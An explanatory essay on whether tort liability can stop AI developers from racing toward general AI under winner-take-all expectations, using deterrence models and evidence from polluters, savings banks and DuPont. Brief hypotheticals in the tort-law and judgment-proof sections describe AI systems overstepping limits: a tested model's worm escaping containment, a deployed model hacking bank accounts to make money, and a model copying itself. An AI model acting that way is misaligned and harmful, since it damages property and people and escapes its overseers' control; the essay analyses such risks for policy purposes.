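# Why AI Liability May Fail to Deter Racing When Developers Expect the Winner to Take All

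## How liability deters, and the argument that it cannot slow a race

AI liability is the set of legal rules that require a company to pay for harm caused by an AI system it builds or releases. Economists value liability for preventing accidents as well as for compensating victims, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. Few other binding rules govern the most capable AI systems, and some legal scholars want to rely heavily on liability to keep the developers of these systems careful.

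A common objection is that liability cannot deter developers where the stakes are highest. Several companies are competing to build general AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Suppose they hold a winner-take-all expectation, the belief that the first developer to succeed will gain nearly all the profit or power. The fear of a lawsuit may then matter very little compared with the fear of coming second. In this debate, racing means developing or releasing AI faster, and with less safety work, than a developer would without rivals. The prize is whatever a developer expects to gain by being first, whether or not the expectation is correct.

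### The rules of tort law

Most claims against an AI developer for injury or damage fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Judges in the United States developed most of tort law case by case, and it varies from state to state. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. The argument that liability cannot slow a race concerns deterrence.

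Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. A motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone is a simple case. The causal link must also be fairly direct, so defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated.

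Strict liability requires people to pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. It applies mainly to activities that are uncommon and stay dangerous however carefully people do them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting nearby.

A plaintiff who wins can collect compensatory damages, which cover the loss. For example, someone who negligently destroys $3,000 of property owes its owner $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but only for particularly egregious conduct, and statutes and the Constitution may limit the amount.

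How these rules apply to AI developers is partly unsettled. Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them at present. Some forms of strict liability cover defective products, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. They also give hypothetical cases that show what a negligence suit might involve. In one, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages property around the world. In another, a user tells a released model to make money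 and it hacks into bank accounts.

Courts have decided few AI liability cases. In 2024 the American Law Institute announced *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for courts. Mark Geistfeld, a reporter for the project, said at the time that there was not yet enough case law to restate. State and federal courts have since taken up a first batch of suits, many of them over chatbots and suicide.

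### The standard model of deterrence

The economic case for liability starts from the fact that an AI system can injure people who neither sold nor bought it, and its price does not reflect that harm, which economists call an externality. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Weil gives the extreme example of a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. That bet is good for the developer but bad for everyone else. Liability is supposed to make the developer weigh the harm to others along with its own gain.

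The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. More care means a lower p. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h,

which is spending on care plus expected harm. The best level of care, written x*, makes this sum as small as possible. Past that point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

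Without liability, the company bears only x, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on care. Under strict liability, it also pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost becomes x + p(x)h, the same as society's, so it chooses x*. Negligence leads to the same level of care if courts set the standard of reasonable care at x*. A company that meets the standard pays only for its care, while one that falls short pays for its lesser care plus any harm it causes, which comes to more on average. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, whereas a court applying negligence must also work out how careful the company was and how careful it should have been.

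In an example with invented figures, an AI company can move fast or carefully. Moving fast earns it $15 billion more but raises the chance of an accident costing $500 billion from 1% to 5%. Expected harm rises from $5 billion to $25 billion. This $20 billion increase exceeds the company's $15 billion gain, so moving fast is a net loss to society. In the model, the $15 billion that a careful company gives up is its spending on care.

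| Rule | Cost to the company of moving carefully | Cost of moving fast | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 15 | 0 | Fast |
| Strict liability, paid in full | 15 + 5 = 20 | 25 | Careful |
| Negligence, where the court treats the haste as careless | 15 | 25 | Careful |
| Negligence, where the court does not judge the pace | 15 | 0 | Fast |

So a company moves carefully if it pays in full and fast if it pays nothing. Under strict liability, it moves carefully as long as it expects to pay more than 375 of the 500 after an accident. Speed adds four percentage points of risk, and 4% of 375 is 15, which is what the company gains by moving fast.

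The company chooses before anyone has been hurt, so its decision depends on the liability it expects rather than the actual award, as Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A good chance of escaping a suit therefore weakens deterrence just as a small award does. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the company in the example expects to pay 250 per accident and moves fast. Shavell's correction is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that an injurer who causes harm has to pay. With q at one half, an award of 1,000 restores the expected payment to 500. This is the main economic argument for damages above the victim's loss, and it does not depend on how blameworthy the defendant was.

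### Care and activity

Economists distinguish the level of care, which is how safely someone does something, from the level of activity, which is whether and how much they do it. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). For a driver, care means watching the road and keeping to a safe speed, and activity means how often they drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model and adding safeguards, while activity includes whether and how soon to build the next, more powerful model.

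Strict liability and negligence lead companies to choose different levels of activity. Suppose a company carries out an activity z times for a total benefit b(z), and each round costs x* in care and causes expected harm of p(x*)h. Society does best if the company stops once the benefit of one more round has fallen to x* + p(x*)h. Under strict liability, the company pays exactly that amount per round, so it stops at that point. Under negligence, a company that takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it continues until the benefit of another round has fallen to x* alone. This excess activity matters most when the expected harm is large even with due care.

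In the running example, the careful company still causes expected harm of 5. If the careful version of its project earned only 3 before any damages, the company would drop the project under strict liability but could go ahead under negligence.

Courts leave activity out of the negligence standard largely because they would struggle to say how much activity is right. Shavell mentions research and development as behaviour that is hard to include in the standard. The problem extends to precautions that courts cannot observe. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a longer survey, gives the example of a driver's glances at the rear-view mirror. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to keep checking the mirror, because the driver pays for the crash regardless of what a court can find out about its cause.

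Racing involves both care and activity. A wrongful-death complaint that Ramakrishnan cites alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by one day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If that is right, the launch date was a decision about activity and the shortened testing was a decision about care. A jury can compare one week of testing with what other developers do, but it has no comparable standard for judging whether OpenAI should have been launching a new model that spring.

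Weil also wants liability to affect when developers release systems. In the AXRP interview he says that a developer who sees a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a system would cause human extinction should wait six months for better tools to inspect it. He favours strict liability partly because he thinks developers would only have to follow well-established safety practices under a negligence standard, and nobody has yet established practices that make very capable systems safe.

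Neither rule makes a company liable for the pressure it puts on its rivals. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model from which Chinese developers learn enough to approach the frontier. OpenAI hurries in response, takes less care, and releases a system that does harm. The victims could sue OpenAI, but Weil thinks they couldn't plausibly hold Meta liable, because the causal link is too remote. He accepts that such arms-race dynamics may call for other remedies, including international coordination.

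### The objection, step by step

Someone can accept all of this economics and still doubt that liability will slow a race to general AI. The argument has five premises.

1. Liability deters only through losses that the decision-maker expects to bear.
2. Those losses are capped.
3. In the most extreme outcomes, nobody ever collects the judgment.
4. The prize for being first outweighs the damages that remain.
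5. Developers believe this and act on it.

The conclusion is that liability does not slow the race.

Premise 1 restates the deterrence model, in which a company's private cost excludes harm it never expects to pay for. The cap in premise 2 exists because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A company that would owe more than it can pay is called judgment-proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law gives a company no financial incentive to guard against the part of a harm that exceeds its capitalisation.

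For premise 3, Weil supplies the reasoning. An award after a true catastrophe would either bankrupt the company or come due when the legal system had stopped working, and if the catastrophe killed everyone there would be nobody left to sue. (He draws a different lesson from this, namely that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened.)

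Ben Gil Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a developer's liability is limited to what it can pay, while being first may bring market share, easier access to capital and perhaps geopolitical power. A company that shifts computing power and money from capabilities to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the race mathematically, assuming that the first to deploy takes almost everything and that a catastrophe harms leader and follower alike. Waiting does not protect a company from a rival's disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice between leading and following. In Tan's model, however, a large enough liability on the company that deploys would still deter it, so he does not conclude that liability cannot slow a race.

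All five premises bear on a single comparison. A developer moves fast when

G > Δp × D,

where G is what it expects to gain from speed, Δp is how much it thinks speed adds to the chance of an accident, and D is what it expects to pay if the accident happens. In the example G is 15, Δp is 4% and D is 500, so the right-hand side is 20 and the company moves carefully. Capped losses and uncollected judgments lower D. The prize raises G. Either can reverse the choice without help from the other: once D falls below 375 an ordinary commercial gain of 15 is enough, and once G rises above 20 the company moves fast even if it pays every dollar of the harm. Someone who accepts both points will expect little from a statute that only makes the damages larger on paper.

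Premise 5 concerns belief because G, Δp and D are all the developer's own estimates. A winner-take-all expectation can therefore defeat liability even if it is false. Suppose the company in the example thinks speed is worth 25 when it is really worth 15. It will move fast even under strict liability with full payment, and will discover the mistake only after taking the risk. Underestimating the danger has the same effect. A company that thinks speed raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 2%, rather than to 5%, expects added damages of only 5 and moves fast. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the most enthusiastic developers could be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". A company that overestimates what it would have to pay, however, will slow down more than its real exposure warrants.

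## Losses capped by what a company owns

When a company is judgment-proof, victims can rarely collect the shortfall from its shareholders, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The cap in premise 2 therefore puts a ceiling on D, the developer's expected payment after an accident, and the ceiling does not rise with the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

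The standard analysis is that of Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000. More generally, if a company has assets A and an accident does harm h, the company pays the smaller of the two. Its expected cost under strict liability is then

x + p(x) × min(h, A),

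where x is again its spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident.

Suppose the company in the running example has assets of $200 billion, less than the $500 billion an accident would cost. Moving fast now adds 4% of $200 billion to its expected damages, or $8 billion instead of $20 billion. The company gains $15 billion from speed, so it moves fast. Liability deters it only if its assets exceed $375 billion.

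| Company's assets | Strict liability: careful / fast | Choice | Negligence, where the court treats haste as careless: careful / fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 / 10 | Fast | 15 / 10 | Fast |
| 350 | 18.5 / 17.5 | Fast | 15 / 17.5 | Careful |
| 400 | 19 / 20 | Careful | 15 / 20 | Careful |
| 500 or more | 20 / 25 | Careful | 15 / 25 | Careful |

The middle rows illustrate Shavell's result that the cap reduces a company's incentive to take care by less under negligence than under strict liability. A company that takes due care avoids the whole expected payment under negligence, but only makes payment less likely under strict liability. The company in the example therefore takes due care under negligence once its assets pass 300. Negligence loses this advantage if the court does not judge the pace of development.

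The cap also affects how much hazardous activity companies take on. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even if it should not, and may then spend too little on safety. Likewise, a company with assets of 200 goes ahead with the careful AI project, which earns 3 and causes expected harm of 5, because it expects to pay only 2 even under strict liability. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, conclude that limited liability draws too much investment into hazardous industries, since a business can be worth owning even when it is a net loss to society.

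As Weil also points out, harm beyond the ceiling does not affect a developer's finances. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 faces a 1% chance of an accident costing 5,000. A safeguard that costs 1 would limit the harm to 1,500. The safeguard saves society 35 on average, but it saves the company nothing, because the accident would bankrupt it with or without the safeguard. The company still has a reason to prevent accidents, but no reason to pay for measures that would only contain them, such as a reliable way to shut down a model that has begun copying itself.

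The cap also weakens the motive to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company (one that cares only about its average result) buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm it might do. This is one reason people have proposed making insurance compulsory.

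Borrowing can further reduce the amount available to victims. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that in a US bankruptcy, accident victims are paid after secured creditors (lenders with a claim on particular assets) and share what remains with the other creditors. A developer with data centres worth 500 and loans of 300 secured on them has at most 200 for victims. Its owners face the same incentives as those of the company with assets of 200, even though the developer looks rich enough to be careful.

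Owners can also take their money out before claims arrive. State law generally lets victims pursue a dissolved company's shareholders for only three to five years, and only for what the shareholders received. Early withdrawal matters most for slow harms such as occupational cancer. Owners would have much less time to take money out if an AI system damaged property within days of its release.

### Why owners may prefer the gamble

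A cap on losses makes risk attractive in itself. Suppose a company with no other assets must choose between a sure gain of 100 and an even chance of gaining 300 or losing 100. Both options average 100. But the company can't pay the loss, so its shareholders receive 300 half the time and nothing the other half. The gamble is therefore worth 150 to them, and lenders or accident victims bear the loss of 100 if it fails. If the possible loss were 1,000, the gamble's average would fall to minus 350, but it would still be worth 150 to the shareholders.

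Economists call such a payoff convex. Shareholders' gains grow with success but their losses are capped, so a wider spread of outcomes raises their average payoff. The effect is smaller when the company has other assets to lose. The gamble is worth 130 to shareholders if the company has 40 to lose, but only its true average if the company has 100 or more, because they then bear the whole loss.

Finance theory treats shares in an indebted company as an option on its assets. If the company owes 120, including any court judgments against it, its shareholders own whatever its assets are worth above 120, or nothing if the assets are worth less. In effect, they can buy the assets by paying off the debts, but they don't have to. An option gains value when the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because its holder benefits from the rises and is protected from the worst of the falls.

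Jensen and Meckling (1976) analyze the conflict between a company's owners and its creditors. Once a company has borrowed at an interest rate suited to a safe project, its owners can gain by switching to a risky one, which economists call risk-shifting. The owners keep the extra profit if the project succeeds, while the lenders share the loss if it fails. Lenders can protect themselves by charging higher interest or by writing limits into the loan contract. Bystanders whom an AI system might injure can do neither, because they have no contract with the developer.

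The temptation to take risks grows as a company nears insolvency. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and debts of 120. A safe project that earns 10 does nothing for its shareholders, because the lenders take all of it. A risky project has a one-in-five chance of gaining 100 and a four-in-five chance of losing 60. It loses 28 on average, but it is worth 16 to the shareholders, who would have 80 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Taking such a risk is known as gambling for resurrection. A developer that expects to fail unless its next model leads the field is in much the same position, even if its accounts look healthy today, because damages would take nothing from it if it was going to fail anyway.

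An executive with a career and savings tied up in one company may dislike such gambles. The company's investors have less reason to, because they can spread their money across many companies. Suppose an investor owns twenty companies, each choosing between a sure 100 and an even chance of 300 or minus 100. Because the investor's losses stop at zero, the expected total is 3,000 if all the companies gamble and 2,000 if they all play it safe. Roughly half the companies that gamble will fail, but the gains from the rest more than make up for it.

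Limited liability helps make such portfolios practical. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) describes the legal scholar Henry Manne's argument that investors with unlimited liability would own fewer companies and watch each one more closely. An accident large enough to damage the whole economy is an exception, because it would hurt the investor's other holdings too.

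A bet-the-company decision risks the whole firm for a large gain. With a convex payoff, where losses are capped but gains are not, the owners may profit from the bet even if it destroys value on average. Liability is a weak check on such a decision because the firm cannot lose the same assets twice. If a developer borrows heavily to build data centres and can repay the loans only if its model succeeds, it has already put at risk most of what a court could take.

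### Evidence from polluters and savings banks

Industrial pollution provides some of the best evidence on how companies behave when the cap changes. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and the bill can exceed what they own. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites Lyondell Chemical, Asarco and Chemtura, which faced claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of those claims.

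Before 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Courts elsewhere required grounds for "piercing the corporate veil", such as fraud or another abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if a court could pierce the veil or the parent had itself operated the polluting facility.

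Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the ruling reduced parents' exposure with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. They used data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parents and controlled for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to cut pollution. These companies took less care without measurably changing their output or employment.

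The details fit the theory of convex payoffs. The effect came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It was also stronger where executives' pay was more sensitive to the volatility of the share price. The average effect is modest, but the change in the law was also modest, since subsidiaries remained liable for their own pollution and other rules still governed how they disposed of waste. A company that expects to escape nearly all of its damages might respond much more strongly.

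Companies can also deliberately lower the cap by moving dangerous work into a firm with few assets. In 1973, Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth only $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

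Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, which gives a company time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues. Using regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, they found that the number of small firms grew faster in relatively hazardous industries than overall industrial trends would suggest. They link the increase to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. However, Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Some may have been independent businesses, so the growth is only indirect evidence that large companies were shedding dangerous work.

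Alberini and Austin found signs of the same evasion in state data on toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability in their own cleanup laws rose from 27 to 40. The results were consistent with companies handing riskier production to smaller firms. Although this evasion weakened deterrence, they found that strict liability still made spills less severe, after adjusting for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it.

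AI developers would find it harder than a pesticide maker did to limit their liability by holding few assets. Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital, which a company worth almost nothing could not raise. But a developer that rents its computing power owns less that a court could seize than one that builds its own data centres.

The best-known case of gambling near insolvency is the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits and financed home mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply early in the decade, they had to pay more on deposits than they earned on their old fixed-rate loans, and many became insolvent. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) describes how many thrifts then used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial real estate. Depositors had little reason to object, because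 a government fund guaranteed their money. Like the potential victims of an AI accident, the fund bore the losses without charging a price that reflected the risk.

Shareholders owned some thrifts and kept the profits of a successful gamble, while depositors owned others, called mutuals. Comparing the two lets economists separate the effect of owners' incentives from the state of the industry. In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997), Esty found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988, and that thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership then invested in riskier assets. In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed one thrift that adopted a riskier strategy only after converting. It failed, but still made significant payouts to its controlling shareholders.

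A 1989 policy change raised the owners' potential losses. Until then, the thrifts' insurer had often kept failed institutions open with public money, and the agency that replaced it initially had no power to do so. Sharma, in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, compared how the balance sheets of stock and mutual thrifts changed after the rescues stopped. If rescues had remained possible, Sharma estimates, stock thrifts would have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities, which were safer than loans. Congress also tightened other rules in 1989, and the comparison removes their influence only if they affected both groups equally.

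The same gap appeared in the next crisis. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, report that 11.5% of stock thrifts in their sample failed between 2007 and 2013, against 2.3% of mutuals. A difference remained after they controlled for local economic shocks and other thrift characteristics. Part of it may come from managers rather than owners. Depositors seldom remove a mutual's managers unless it is close to failing, so those managers have a personal reason to avoid risk.

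Managers are also one reason to doubt that every company near ruin will gamble. Akey and Appel cite several studies whose results do not fit risk-shifting, including work by Gormley and Matsa. In *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010), Gormley and Matsa found that companies' response to the risk of large liabilities was related to managers' shareholdings and to outside governance. Executives who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy may refuse a bet that shareholders would like to take. They are less likely to refuse if they hold a lot of stock or options, since they then share the owners' convex payoff.

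### Deep pockets and valuable companies

Premise 2 is weakest for the largest technology companies. Alphabet, which owns Google, passed a market value of $4 trillion in January 2026, and Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion. An accident costing $500 billion would not use up the value of any of them, so the cap would not change the incentives in the running example. Anthropic is a closer case because investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, just above the $375 billion at which the company in the example starts to take care.

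A company's valuation measures what its owners could lose, which is the relevant figure for deterrence, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Much of a young AI company's value comes from profits investors expect in the future, and they might stop expecting those profits after a disastrous accident. The owners would then have lost everything, as the theory requires, but the victims would go largely unpaid.

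The cap applies to every company if the accident is large enough. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If courts valued each death at $5 million, the damages would come to $5 trillion, more than Alphabet was worth when its market value passed $4 trillion. Even the richest developer would then have no more financial reason to prevent an accident that killed ten million people than one that killed one million.

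Rich companies also back AI developers without taking on their debts. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Google holds one in Anthropic. If either developer went bankrupt after an accident, its investors would ordinarily lose only their stakes. They would also be liable for their own wrongdoing, such as carelessly putting a dangerous model into their products. A court could pierce the corporate veil and make them pay the developer's debts, but normal dealings between a company and its owners are not usually grounds for that.

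The strongest economic reply to premise 2 comes from research on franchise value in banking. Franchise value is the present value of the profits a company can expect to earn if it stays in business, so a bank with a valuable franchise has something to lose beyond its present assets. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition had reduced the value of US banks' charters and so led them to take more risk. Keeley argues that banks failed in the 1980s because many of them no longer had much to lose.

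Demsetz and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank, which has little capital and no franchise value. Its owners lend to a risky technology start-up because they will profit if the loan succeeds and lose little if the bank fails. The start-up becomes the leader of its industry, and the bank can now expect years of profitable business with it. The owners then become cautious, because failure would cost them those profits.

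Demsetz and colleagues tested the pattern using data on more than 100 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They estimated franchise value by comparing a bank's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and measured risk mainly by the volatility of its share price. Banks with more franchise value took less risk. They held more capital and spread their lending more widely, but were about as likely as other banks to make risky loans.

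By this reasoning, a highly valued AI company should be careful even if it owns little that a court could seize. In a bankruptcy, its shareholders would lose the whole business, including the profits they expect from future models. If those expected profits make the company worth 1,000, it has a strong reason to avoid an accident costing 500, even if its buildings and equipment would sell for only 50.

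The comparison with banks fails if caution can also destroy a company's value. A prudent bank can expect to keep its profits from efficient management and long relationships with borrowers, but a frontier AI developer's value may depend on staying ahead of its rivals. Suppose the company in the example is worth 1,000 and would pay damages in full, so that moving carefully costs 5 less than moving fast. If moving carefully also adds a 1% chance that the company falls behind and loses everything, the expected cost of care rises by 10 and the company moves fast. An added chance of 0.5% would make the two choices equal.

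A higher valuation can make this problem worse. Suppose moving fast adds four percentage points to the chance of an accident that bankrupts the company. If moving carefully adds more than four points to the chance of losing the company to a rival, then the more the company is worth, the stronger its reason to race. Google also profits from advertising, so it may have less to fear from releasing a model six months late than a company that sells only AI. That advantage shrinks if its executives believe a rival's AI will replace the search engine its advertising depends on.

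## Judgments that would never be collected

Premise 3 of the objection concerns uncollected judgments, which are damages that a company legally owes and could afford but never pays. For example, a developer with enough money to pay $500 billion in damages might never have to. Unlike insolvency, which limits how much a company pays after an accident, uncollected judgments lower the chance that it pays anything, and having more assets does not raise that chance.

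A judgment could go uncollected because a catastrophe has killed the people who would sue or destroyed the courts. It could also go uncollected because the developer has become so powerful, or so necessary to a government, that nobody enforces it.

Suppose half of all accidents in the running example end in one of these ways. Speed then adds 10 to the company's expected damages instead of 20. Since the company gains 15 from speed, it moves fast even if it is fully solvent. It will do so whenever it thinks that more than a quarter of accidents will cost it nothing.

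This calculation assumes the company cares only about average outcomes. Shavell (2002) notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that a 10% chance of owing $100,000 deters someone who dislikes risk more than a certain bill for $10,000. A risk-averse board might likewise treat a 50% chance of paying 500 as worse than a certain loss of 250.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to sue

Insolvency is the only financial obstacle to compensation that Weil lists. If the legal system collapsed, survivors could have a valid claim against a company that still had assets, but there would be no court to hear the claim and no officials to seize the assets.

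Adding defendants would not help much. A reader of Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested spreading liability across programmers, operators and the company. Weil replied that this would increase the most that defendants could pay by less than a factor of ten. It would not help at all if no one was alive to sue or be sued.

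Even if courts would still function after most plausible AI accidents, liability might not cover most of the expected harm. A model that empties bank accounts or shuts down a hospital's computers would produce ordinary lawsuits. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too severe for compensation. If 99 accidents out of 100 cause 1 unit of harm each and the other causes 1,000, victims can collect after 99% of accidents, but 91% of the harm goes uncompensated.

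Which figure matters for racing depends on which failures haste makes more likely. If a company saves time by skipping a test that would catch both small and large failures, the damages for small failures may be enough to make it run the test. In the running example, those damages would have to add more than 15 to the company's expected costs. If haste mainly raises the chance of catastrophe, ordinary lawsuits will hardly affect the decision.

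The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, and no court has to enforce that penalty. Weil agrees that this gives them a reason for care, but says the loss is "orders of magnitude less bad for them than for the world". To illustrate the gap with invented figures, suppose a company's decision-makers together value their lives and fortunes at $1 trillion. They would accept up to a 1.5% added risk of extinction in return for $15 billion. If each of the world's eight billion people is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use for a life, the loss to the world is $80,000 trillion. A gain of $15 billion then justifies an added risk of only about one in five million.

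Fear of death therefore deters a developer that thinks haste adds several percentage points of risk. It does little to restrain one that puts the added risk at one in a thousand, although that is still thousands of times more than the gain could justify. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that many people put the total risk from AI above 10%. If they are right, some developers may be misjudging their own interests, and liability is a poor way to correct that. Weil accepted that liability alone would do less to restrain companies whose leaders dismiss the danger.

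### Developers beyond the reach of the courts

A commenter under Weil's LessWrong post worried that relying on tort law might discourage only "small" incidents, and only if the offender could not gain control of the future before the courts ruled. A case over a large incident would be enormous and complex, and judges would hear it while the political system and the economy were still dealing with the aftermath. Meanwhile, the developer could keep improving its systems. By the time of the verdict, it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, including states.

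Weil endorsed a narrower version of the concern. His proposal would add punitive damages after smaller accidents, so it works badly if dangerous systems give no warning before a catastrophe, or if developers expect none. Liability can therefore deter large incidents only where smaller, more likely ones accompany them. He did not address the possibility that an offender might gain control while the case was still under way. Another commenter argued that a company able to kill millions of people or disrupt the world economy would become a geopolitical power, and might care much less about national laws.

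The prospect of dominance weakens deterrence in a way that the prospect of catastrophe does not, because moving fast may itself put a company beyond the reach of the courts. Suppose the company in the example would certainly have to pay damages if it moved carefully, but has a 40% chance of winning and escaping payment if it moves fast. Suppose also that an accident is equally likely whether or not it wins. Its expected damages are 5 if it is careful and 15 if it is fast, instead of the 25 it would face if it always had to pay. Moving fast therefore adds 10 in expected damages, less than the 15 the company gains from speed. Even a 20% chance of winning would make the two choices equally profitable.

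Assuming that a company could become too powerful for the state to control is a far stronger assumption than assuming it could lead a market. Officials can still seize a market leader's offices, bank accounts and data centres. But a developer that believes it would escape state control by building general AI first has less reason to fear a judgment, even if it is wrong.

A government could also let a developer off even if it had the power to collect, because it might need the developer's systems for defence or fear that a large award would hand the lead to another country. Congress gave nuclear power producers partial relief in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability and required them to insure themselves up to the limit. Weil opposes copying the act for AI because developers would escape the cost of the worst accidents.

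A government that depends on a developer has little reason to cancel a judgment the company can pay and still keep working. It would be more tempted to do so if the award would cripple the company, so political protection probably matters most near the point where the company's assets would run out anyway.

If the state takes over a developer, liability may stop working altogether. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, observes that many governments are shielded from lawsuits by default, and that even where they waive that protection, officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. Weil also notes that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. Treaties could oblige countries to enforce each other's judgments, but Weil doubts elsewhere that such a treaty is practical, and the countries that would matter most are the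 United States and China.

### DuPont's calculation

The American chemical company DuPont shows how a rich firm can profit from doing harm even if it foresees a very large bill. For decades it used the toxic chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's choices from thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits.

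By 1984 DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in local drinking water. Executives met that May to consider three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to burn the waste, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

The equipment would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales put the harm from continued pollution at $369 million or more, so the equipment was clearly worth its cost to society. Their estimate covers only six diseases among 70,000 people living near the plant and leaves out all damage to the environment.

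DuPont's decision in 1984 not to spend $19 million to avoid future liability may have made financial sense for its shareholders. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring, but most of that came in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. Spending the $19 million would have made financial sense only if the chance of being caught was above 19%.

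Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have estimated a lower chance, because the victims won through several pieces of luck. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a poison claim the cost of medical monitoring. The victims' lawyers put settlement money into a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to specific diseases. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be 6.25%.

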